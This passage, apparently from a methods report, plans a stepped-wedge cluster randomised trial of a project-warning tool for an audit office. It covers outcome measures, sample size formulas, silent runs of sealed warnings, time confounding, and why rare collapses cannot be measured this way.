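The main outcome would be whether, in the six months after its review, a project misses a major milestone by more than a month or its expected cost rises by more than 10 per cent. Assessors who don't know which authorities could see the warnings would check this from contracts and payments rather than progress reports, because people may write the reports differently when a tool reads them.

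Suppose 30 per cent of projects have such a setback without the tool, and the office wants to know whether the tool can reduce this to 24 per cent. If chance assigned each project separately, the number needed in each group would be

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.30 and *p*₂ is 0.24, and the constant 7.85 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level. The trial needs about 860 projects in each group, or 1,700 in all.

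The staggered trial needs more projects, because those in the same authority share managers and suppliers, and because the office has to separate the tool's effect from changes over time. If differences between authorities account for 5 per cent of the variation in outcomes, the trial needs about 4,800 projects. Forty authorities with 20 projects each per six-month period would supply that number in six periods, or three years.

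The 2,400 projects with sealed warnings would also serve as a silent run. About 720 of them would have a setback, enough to measure the tool's hit rate for setbacks to within several percentage points. For the projects with visible warnings, the office should record how often managers acted, how many hours they spent and how many sound projects they delayed. It could then weigh the tool's benefits against the lost time and delays.

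The analysis has to compare authorities with each other within the same six months. More authorities have the tool later in the trial, so a fall in building costs in the third year could otherwise look like a benefit of the warnings. Outside events can also disrupt the plan. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* notes that some of the hospital wards had to take Covid-19 patients during the trial.

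Two choices would affect what the result means. The first is whether to train managers to use the warnings, as Penda did. If the office does, the trial measures the tool and the training together, which is sensible if the office would provide the same training everywhere afterwards. The second is whether to test one fixed version of the tool or a policy of always using the latest one.

A staggered trial is fairly easy to defend politically, since every authority eventually gets the tool and few offices could install it everywhere at once. A safety board could use the same plan with regional inspection teams and count serious faults still unrepaired after 90 days.

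Neither body could use such a trial to measure the effect on disasters. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients, and they did not extend their trial. If 1 per cent of the audit office's projects collapsed, the office would need about 70,000 projects to detect a one-fifth reduction in collapses, even if it randomised projects individually. At 1,600 new projects a year, that would take about 44 years.
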